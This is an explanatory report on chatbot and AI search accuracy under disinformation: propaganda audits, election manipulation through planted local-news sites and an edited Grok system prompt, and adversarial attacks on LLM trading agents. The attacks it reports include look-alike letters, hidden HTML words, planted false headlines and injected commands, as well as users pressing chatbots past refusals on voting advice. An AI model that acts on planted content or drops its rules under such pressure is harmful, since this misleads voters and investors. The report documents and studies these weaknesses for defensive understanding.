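The reporters checked whether each chatbot answer corrected the claim at the start, accurately examined the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They rated an answer a debunk if it did all three, a complete failure if it did none, and "muddled" otherwise. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

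| | Complete failures | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 12 of 180 answers | 6.7% | 4–11% |
| Search engines | 18 of 120 pages | 15.0% | 10–22% |

The difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a rough interval of 1 to 16. The uncertainty could be greater, because the 300 results cover only 15 stories, and if one tool gets a story wrong, others are likely to as well. If this overlap halved the effective number of results, the interval would run from about −2 to 19 points and include zero. But both kinds of tool received the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than the simple formula implies.

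On this evidence, chatbots are probably somewhat better than search engines at handling state propaganda, and are unlikely to be much worse. The 15% figure for search combines Google with Russia's Yandex, so it is not a rate for Google alone. The comparison also favors search engines in one way, because a page passed if it contained a single good link, whether or not anyone would have clicked it.

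Chatbots may do better because they can compare sources and search in several languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about cases in which a chatbot found the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, because the second is usually better.

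The AI summaries above search results failed completely more often than chatbots or ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, DuckDuckGo's summaries debunked fewer, and Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half.

Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. This objection has some force for muddled answers but little for complete failures, which by definition challenged nothing. Google also said that such questions are rare, which is probably true, though none of these audits measures how many people ask them.

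After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. That protects users who ask those exact questions, but a later audit with the same list would record an improvement even if Bing's summaries were no better in general.

NPR's results help to explain the gap between the 2025 audits. The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. Of the remaining 45 or so, 12 were complete failures and the rest were muddled. The failure rate is 7% if only complete failures count, which is close to the academics' 5%. It rises to about 25%, closer to NewsGuard's usual results, if muddled answers count too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to count answers that repeat a false story but also hedge. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who led the DCWeekly study, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing,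 but doubted that a caveat below several paragraphs of disinformation is much of an excuse.

### What a published fact-check changes

In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Wack and colleagues tested whether filling voids with fact-checks helps models reject false claims. They used 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations and collected nine responses per fabrication from each of four leading models, 2,268 in total. The models rejected fabrications 93% of the time when someone had published a fact-check and 76% of the time when nobody had. A single article was sometimes enough to move a model from hedging to outright rejection.

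Some of that gap may have other causes. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already spreading widely, and those stories also attract ordinary news coverage, which would help a model even without the fact-check. The 76% also means that models rejected most of the fabrications nobody had checked, probably because many such stories are implausible or resemble older propaganda.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content that its staff had covered, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal fallings-out. Chatbots gave false information both before and after Full Fact published its articles. Full Fact collected examples and didn't measure a rate, so its findings don't contradict Wack's 93%. But the examples show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

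Developers can make chatbot fact-checking more reliable by giving the model existing fact-checks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database currently the most promising approach to automated fact-checking. The study used only one American fact-checker, PolitiFact, and most of the claims were older than the test, so the database already contained the answers. Breaking news is harder to check because no one has published a fact-check yet.

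NewsGuard (2025) audited chatbots in June 2025, when false claims about fast-moving events spread before reliable reports appeared. The chatbots repeated false claims in 28.5% of answers and gave no answer in another 11.5%. Customers asking about a small regional bank would face the same lack of reliable reports, since few fact-checkers cover such banks.

Propagandists can also imitate fact-checks. Russia sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network, which presents the government's version of events as fact-checking. Such a network could easily mislead a model that treats anything labelled a fact-check as reliable.

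### Answers in other languages

The data-void explanation predicts that chatbots will do worse in languages with less reliable material on a subject. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. They found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures.

A more detailed test followed in July 2026. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten pro-China falsehoods to 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin. They reported malign prompts separately from neutral and leading ones, which makes their figures easier to interpret than most of NewsGuard's. With the neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots gave false information in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. Five of the falsehoods concerned Taiwan and five concerned the West:

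| Falsehoods about | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Subject affected accuracy more than language did. Chatbots did worse on Taiwan in English than on the West in Mandarin, which fits the idea that they fail when few independent outlets have reported a story. Taiwanese local politics gets little coverage from international media but constant coverage from Chinese state media. However, with only five falsehoods per row, one unusually convincing story could explain much of the difference.

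Mistral's chatbot was asked a neutral question about whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. In English, it found no credible evidence of such a petition, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Asked about the same petition, Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that Viginum has linked to a network of fake news outlets run by Chinese state media employees. Copilot was therefore repeating a planted story.

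A chatbot can also do worse in English than in another language. Euronews (2025) cites a report in the French newspaper Les Echos that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France, President Emmanuel Macron and Brigitte Macron 58% of the time in English but only 31% in French. A likely reason is that French newspapers had covered and corrected those stories in far more detail than English-language ones. Mistral instead said the gap arose because only some versions of its assistant could search the web.

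China probably influences chatbots' answers in Chinese through training data as well as search results. Lin and Blachez cite a 2026 study in Nature which found that almost a quarter of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used open training dataset overlapped substantially with the wording of state-coordinated media. NPR reports that the study also found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extends to other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can influence answers in that language much more easily than the Pravda network can, because the network has to compete with a free press in most of the languages it uses.

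### What moves the headline number

An audit's results can change within weeks depending on which falsehoods it tests. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded a failure rate of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The chatbots may have improved slightly, but NewsGuard also switched to a new set of claims, and June had been a month of breaking news. Each monthly audit uses about ten claims, so two or three difficult ones can raise the failure rate by several points.

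Audit results also depend on how broad the questions are, not only on whether they are neutral or leading. The academic audit's broad questions produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, while its narrow ones produced 34 in 320, or 11%. An auditor could report 0% or 11% as the rate at which chatbots cite Russian propaganda, and either would be accurate for the questions asked.

Grading the same answers by a different rule can change the failure rate even more. In June 2024 NewsGuard collected 570 chatbot answers about 19 false stories from Dougan's network of fake local news sites. The chatbots repeated the story without a caution in 152 answers, repeated it with a caution in 29, declined to answer in 144 and debunked the story in 245. Counting only repetition without a caution gives a failure rate of 27%. Adding the cautioned answers gives 32%, the figure NewsGuard published, and adding the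 refusals as well gives 57%.

Refusals also affect the best-known trend in these audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes the rest of the result, that refusals fell from 31% to zero.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
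|---|---|---|
| False | 18% | 35% |
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots gave nearly twice as many false answers, but they also gave more correct ones, so the false share of their answers rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers making chatbots more willing to answer and connecting them to the web.

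Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the audit is for. Lin and Blachez found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026) that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal does not tell the user anything false, so the 53% overstates how often these chatbots mislead people. But censors want these subjects to go undiscussed, and a measure that counted only false statements would miss the refusals.

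Rankings of individual chatbots are less reliable than the totals. The Decoder published NewsGuard's August 2025 results by company, which ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection. Each company's score came from 30 answers, so the rough intervals are 3–26% for Claude and 39–73% for Inflection. That is enough to distinguish the best from the worst, but not Claude from Gemini, which scored 17% with an interval of 7–34%.

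Failure rates are higher when an audit combines several faults into one score. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 study by Forum AI, 90% of chatbot answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

A similar effect appears when researchers grade whole answers instead of single claims. The AI company Oumi ran 1,609 short factual questions through Google and found that 91% of the AI Overviews gave the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Xu and colleagues, who checked individual claims, found no support for just 11% of them. These results sound far apart, but an Overview in Xu's data contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, the chance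 that all 13 had it would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 22%

so 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. In practice unsupported claims probably cluster in certain Overviews, which would make the share lower. An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false. Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches that users don't see, so a claim may have a source that the Overview doesn't cite next to it.

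Little of this error comes from manipulation, and citing better sources may not reduce it much. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of a cited site had little to do with whether the page supported the claim, so an Overview can cite a reputable newspaper for something the newspaper never reported.

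## Elections and politics: tampering, partisan sources and wrong answers

The company that runs a chatbot can slant its political answers, and so can a campaign or publisher whose pages the chatbot draws on. A chatbot can also mislead voters without any interference. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, testers found many errors that did not come from tampering, and a network of websites apparently built for chatbots to read. The best-documented tampering happened inside an AI company a year and a half earlier.

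### Grok's changed instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

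xAI, Musk's company behind Grok, explained the episode on Thursday night. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI promised new checks on its employees. The company did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Outsiders can now read them, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

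Only xAI knows exactly what the edit said, but the evidence of manipulation is unusually strong because the company admitted the change and said when it happened. People who plant web pages to manipulate AI answers rarely do either.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February 2025. Two such changes in about three months suggest its controls were weak. In May, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, but xAI did not say whether the 14 May edit had caused this.

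In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material from its training data. He said that a language model does not precisely understand its system prompt. An operator may therefore get answers that nobody asked for, which makes it harder to infer someone's intentions from a chatbot's behaviour.

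Officials can also pressure AI companies to change their chatbots' answers. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general challenged AI companies over what their chatbots said about Donald Trump. Two legal experts told Platformer, for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, that the companies had a strong legal position. They cited *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A company could still decide that giving in is cheaper than a dispute, and its users might never learn why the answers had changed.

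### Campaigns start writing for chatbots

Campaigns can try to influence a chatbot's answers by changing the material it draws on, since they can't edit its system prompt. Six months before the midterms, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, interviewed more than a dozen political strategists and found that most had hardly begun doing this. American Bridge 21st Century, a group that researches Republican candidates' weaknesses for the Democrats, had already started publishing its research in a form that AI tools can easily search. Its president, Pat Dennis, said that nobody had yet written a playbook for this work.

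The strategists advised candidates to state their background and positions in direct language on their own sites, and to spread the same material across many platforms. They believed that Gemini relies more on YouTube, which Google owns, than other chatbots do, and that Grok relies more on X. Wikipedia matters too, but campaigns find it harder to edit. Two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built a tool, Caucus AI, that records chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources they cite.

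None of this is deceptive in itself. A campaign that publishes its candidate's real positions in plain language helps voters as well as itself, and opposition research can be accurate. Officials at the AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation by anyone, including political actors, but a campaign's own description of itself contains no hidden commands for the models to resist.

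### Local news with one subject

Some publishers disguise campaigning as news, on what critics call "pink slime" sites. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico Magazine, using election prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer called a cited site partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source mentioned in the text was a partisan site.

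The rate ran from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). The rough 95% intervals are 15–49% and 51–85%, so the audit can barely separate the top of the ranking from the bottom. If NewsGuard picked races that these sites covered, the 48% doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest here, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

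Two Alaskan sites show what readers don't learn when the labels are missing. American Independent Media, a progressive publisher, runs The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, identified both owners and had to explain that it had no connection to The Alaska Independent. A voter who sees "The Alaska Independent" cited in an answer about the state's Senate race has no reason to suspect that a progressive publisher runs it.

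The audit tested for disclosure rather than accuracy, so an answer that cited one of these sites for a true statement about a candidate's voting record could still count towards the 48%.

A month later NPR found a network of sites that seems to have been made with chatbots in mind. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that sites of unknown origin were appearing in ChatGPT's answers about important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), the digital security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 related sites, which mostly promoted Democrats. Whoever owns the sites set them all up on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes.

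One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan. It had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th congressional district. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in that district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon.

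The best evidence of intent is how the sites were built. They explicitly allowed access to a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Many articles were written as questions and answers, and every site had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models, a file most websites lack. But NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate the network promoted. The sites could be the work of a party ally, a consultant looking for clients or someone else.

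To measure reach, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on 22 and 23 October:

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Cited the network in 19 of 37 answers |
| Gemini | Never cited it; declined to answer 7 questions |
| Google Search | No network site on the first page of results |
| Google's AI Overviews | Never mentioned it |

NPR asked each question only once, so ChatGPT's true rate for these questions could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 67%, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large to be due to chance. Google said it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". Earlier in October, VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites on the first page of Google's results, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site. Google's filters therefore seem to have missed the network at first and caught it later.

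OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, and that the company acts when someone reports a problem. NPR then ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers repeated the praise for McCann's plan. As in the Pravda audits, the chatbot sometimes cited a site without adopting its message.

NPR did not show that the sites published false claims about the candidates. Most were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to tailor their message to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crosses into deception. A site that does this misleads readers about who is behind it, as does a paid article that poses as an independent review. ChatGPT passed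 that deception on to voters by treating the Beacon as just another source.

### Wrong answers that nobody planted

A manipulated answer does extra harm only if it is worse than what the voter would otherwise have received, and ordinary answers were often poor. The largest test is *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers from seven AI tools about 63 close races. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble real searches more than prompts an auditor writes to make a chatbot fail.

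In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a fact that was wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied widely by tool. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven tools supplied equal shares of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

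These errors need no manipulator. Voting rules differ by state and change between elections, and old pages stay online.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' objections. Anthropic said that part of the research had used Claude's API, where some of the consumer app's safeguards may not have been active, which could matter because voters use the app. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the API and the app internally and found similar results. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

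Other tests produced very different rates, mostly because they counted different faults:

| Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear factual error, all election questions | 5.1% |
| Same test | A clear error or a misleading claim, all election questions | 10.9% |
| Same test | A wrong or outdated fact, voting questions only | 13.9% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error, election questions | nearly 36% |
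| Washington Post | No congressional district given for an address | 48% |

The Forum AI study, which Bloomberg reported in May, included Grok, while the nonprofit's did not. It also came five months before the October sample, which gave companies time to improve their tools. Counting omissions raises the rate further. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a September study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. In a study described by CyberScoop, ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A list that names only the leading candidates contains no false statement, but anyone who relies on it won't learn about the others.

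A Washington Post test shows that bad sources can cause errors even when nobody is trying to manipulate the answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for trusted suppliers of election information, but their chatbots still made errors.

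Users can also push a chatbot past its own rules. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, described a test in which NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, often including the remark that the user was in a hurry, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave the liberal and the conservative lists of recommended candidates. Gemini did not give a list to any of the three voters.

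OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of its US conversations in one September week. Both objections limit what the test can show about how often voters get such answers, but it is ordinary for a voter to mention being in a hurry.

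With a baseline, an auditor can estimate how much of a problem planted pages cause:

share due to planting = (rate with planted pages − rate without) ÷ rate with planted pages

If 20% of answers were misleading in races with planted sites and 14% in similar races without them (both invented figures), planting would account for 6 of the 20 points, or 30% of the misleading answers in the races with planted sites. The baseline for citations of the Kalamazoo Beacon is zero, since nobody could cite it before it existed. But nobody has a baseline for the order in which ChatGPT lists candidates, so McCann might have come first even without planting.

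Chatbots' answers drift over time, so comparing answers from before and after a campaign would not settle the matter either. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a team that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted. An auditor would need to track races with and without planted sites over the same weeks.

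### A party newspaper in Japan

The most detailed evidence from outside the United States concerns Japan's 2026 snap election. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment with 36,300 invented voter profiles that varied in gender, region and political views. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, in Japanese, which party each voter should choose. Changing the voter's position on one issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points.

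That is what a voting guide should do, but the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. The party holds about 0.9% of seats in the lower house. Several other parties took similar positions on the issues in the test, so matching on policy alone should have spread the recommendations among them. Newer models, including one from Anthropic, gave much the same result.

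The researchers suspect that the cause is the party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, a free daily that covers parliament, defence and the cost of living. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When asked to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models always classified the major newspapers and broadcasters correctly but often labelled the party's site as independent journalism. Meanwhile, large Japanese newspapers have blocked AI crawlers to protect their business, and the Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity.

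This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not rerun the experiment without the party's pages, and the models may have favoured the party for another reason, such as unusually clear positions on the issues. The experiment also does not suggest that the party set out to influence chatbots. *Akahata* is a long-established newspaper with an open website. If the researchers are right, the party gained an advantage because independent newspapers were no longer competing with its pages as sources for the models.

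### Local races and the final weeks

City council races are more likely than national ones to be data voids. Five of NPR's 37 questions were about Michigan city council candidates covered by the Wolverine State Report, a network site. ChatGPT cited that site in all five answers. This is a small sample, but the result fits what the audits of Russian propaganda found about obscure subjects.

A campaign that disguises its material as local journalism also benefits from imitating the kind of news source these tools cite most. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations in the nonprofit's study, compared with 10.8% for national news and 4.6% for campaigns' own websites. Many places have few local reporters left to contradict the material.

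New accusations create a similar gap even in well-covered races. When the nonprofit's researchers asked about attacks on candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. Reference sites are slow to cover a new accusation, if they cover it at all, while the people making it publish at once. The researchers asked only about attacks on Democrats, in ten races, so the pattern might differ for attacks on Republicans.

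Timing also helps manipulators. The 37 sites appeared seven weeks before election day, and ChatGPT was citing them within about five weeks. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May, and the Juneau Independent reported on the state's partisan sites ten weeks later, on 7 August. At that pace, a report exposing a site launched in September would appear after the vote, when people could no longer change their ballots.

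These gaps are wider in Spanish. The nonprofit asked four questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Voters who get no answer may turn to whatever else they can find in their own language.

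### When every fact is true

An auditor can check a false registration deadline against one official page. Judging whether an answer about a candidate is fairly balanced requires deciding what a fair answer would include, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

NOTUS asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper, a Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, and his record on crime. According to the answer, critics call Cooper soft on crime for commuting death sentences and supporting bail reform, among other things, while supporters point to overcrowded prisons during the pandemic. An auditor could verify each item and still not know whether the list was fair, because putting the supporters first or leaving out one commutation would change the impression without adding an error.

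Both parties' allies already complain about this kind of selection. Fox News reports that the Media Research Center, a conservative group, accuses chatbots of relying on left-wing media. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning partisan sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The difference may therefore reflect how much each side published rather than any political preference in the models. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to give the models equal amounts of material from each side.

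Other tests don't require defining a perfectly balanced answer. An auditor can swap the candidates' parties and see whether the tone changes, or remove one source and see whether the ranking changes. The auditor should repeat each question many times, since ChatGPT's description of McCann varied between runs. It is even easier to check whether an answer discloses who owns its sources. In NewsGuard's audit, almost none of the answers that cited a partisan site did.

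An operator could use the same weakness less noticeably than the person who edited Grok did. Users caught that edit within hours because it put South Africa into answers about baseball. An instruction to prefer certain newspapers, or to mention one party's scandals first, would affect only political questions, and each answer might pass a fact-check. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, raise the same possibility, although covert arguments barely moved opinions in their experiment. Outsiders would need access to the system prompt or a long record of answers to the same questions to detect such an instruction.

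## Finance: trading systems, investment advice and fake sellers

False text can move money directly in finance because some programs trade on what they read, whereas in politics a manipulated answer must first change someone's mind. Researchers have manipulated such programs many times in simulations, but nobody has documented a case at a real fund. The evidence about people who ask chatbots for investment advice is thinner and consists mostly of examples. A large test of live chatbots examined the risk to shoppers, but it did not measure whether anyone lost money.

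### How a headline becomes a trade

A trading program that reads the news has to turn words into numbers. A language model first identifies which company a headline is about, then scores the headline from −1 (very bad news) to +1 (very good news). *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) includes a research prompt that instructs the model to give two numbers instead, a direction (0 for a fall, 1 for a rise) and a strength between 0 and 1.

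The program then combines the score with other information. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, used this rule:

signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the program relies on past prices and on news. The program buys the stock if the signal is above a set threshold, bets that the price will fall if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

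As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a program owns 10,000 shares in the small regional bank, worth $20 each. It weights prices and news equally, forecasts a 1% rise and has a threshold of 0.05. Then a false headline reports that the bank has frozen withdrawals.

| | Genuine headlines only | With the false headline |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −1.0 |
| Average sentiment | 0.2 | −0.1 |
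| Signal | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105 | 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.045 |
| Action | Keep the shares | Sell them and hold cash |

The program sells the next morning at $18.50, because the rumour has already pushed the price down. The bank denies the story, the price returns to $20, and the program buys the shares back. It has lost $15,000 (10,000 × $1.50), or 7.5% of the position. But if unrelated bad news had pushed the price down to $17 before the program bought back, selling on the false headline would have left it $15,000 better off than keeping the shares.

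Averaging sentiment over a week would have prevented this sale. If the six previous days had each averaged 0.2, the signal would have been about 0.084, still above the threshold.

### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues' trading program averaged sentiment over seven days but was still vulnerable. It traded ten large US stocks with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. Without an attack, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

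In each test, the researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day in a way human readers would not notice. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the model didn't recognise the company. The other hid words about losses and layoffs in the headline's web code. The researchers repeated this for every stock and day, about 8,000 tests in all.

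| | Look-alike letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99% | 66% |
| Average change in return | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

These figures are changes in the return over 14 months, although the paper's summary calls them annual. On average the attacked program still earned more than 15%, so reading the news still helped. In the worst case it earned 1.5%, much less than the version that ignored the news.

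Both methods caused their largest loss, which was the same size, with Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. This suggests that the program missed one very profitable trade and that the choice of method hardly mattered. Altering Nvidia headlines one day later raised the return by 4.6 points. The tests replayed a single stretch of market history, so the size of each loss depends heavily on how those stocks moved next.

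### False news works better than orders

Changing the code of a published headline requires access to a news site or feed. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a weaker attacker who can only post text where a trading agent will read it. Their agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks.

Planted false news changed 62% of a trading agent's decisions, while planted commands changed only 14%. The agent's fixed trading policy helped it ignore stray commands but also required it to act on news. Two short news items, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run.

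The wording of the arrest story seemed to matter more than the claim. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent phrasing, the story's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. This result comes from one stock and five runs per wording, so it needs repeating. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the agent's feed did not protect it, but these were general market commentary and none contradicted the false story.

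The five strongest attacks changed 45% of GPT-5's decisions, about the same share as for the older GPT-4o, although GPT-5 ignored the arrest story when it held no shares in the company. In most tests, the false item was labelled as adversarial, which may have made the models look safer than they are. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when shown as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

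Wang and Saxena also measured how trades prompted by false news affected an account with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of credit. Each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000 worth of stock, but a single item hardly affected the final balance. A two-month campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 richer on average than it would have been without the campaign, because prices were rising, while false bad news left it $309 poorer. Whether the victim lost money therefore depended on the market, even though the attacker controlled the trades. To profit, an attacker would need their own money to trade ahead of the victims.

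Subtler changes had less effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small edits to real news for a simulated Bitcoin agent, such as changing a figure or the stated cause of a price move. Planted items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, but only 26.7% of its decisions changed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research, wrongly reports the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision. AutoRedTrader also rewrote the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news cannot do. The edited news alone would therefore probably have changed fewer than 26.7% of decisions.

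### Four hundred agents and one headline

A false story could do more damage if many agents sold at once. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three 2026 models a position in one stock and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. When 400 simulated agents traded on decisions like these, the headline crashed the market in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges impose after sharp price moves in large stocks never started in 300 runs. An automatic freeze on orders, or a strict loss limit outside the model, removed the effect.

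The crash depends on the agents behaving alike. Each sells its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. Real investors use different models and news feeds, check them at different times and often disagree, so some would probably buy as the price fell. The simulation shows what could happen if agents became very similar, but not how likely that is. The question now has practical relevance because the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

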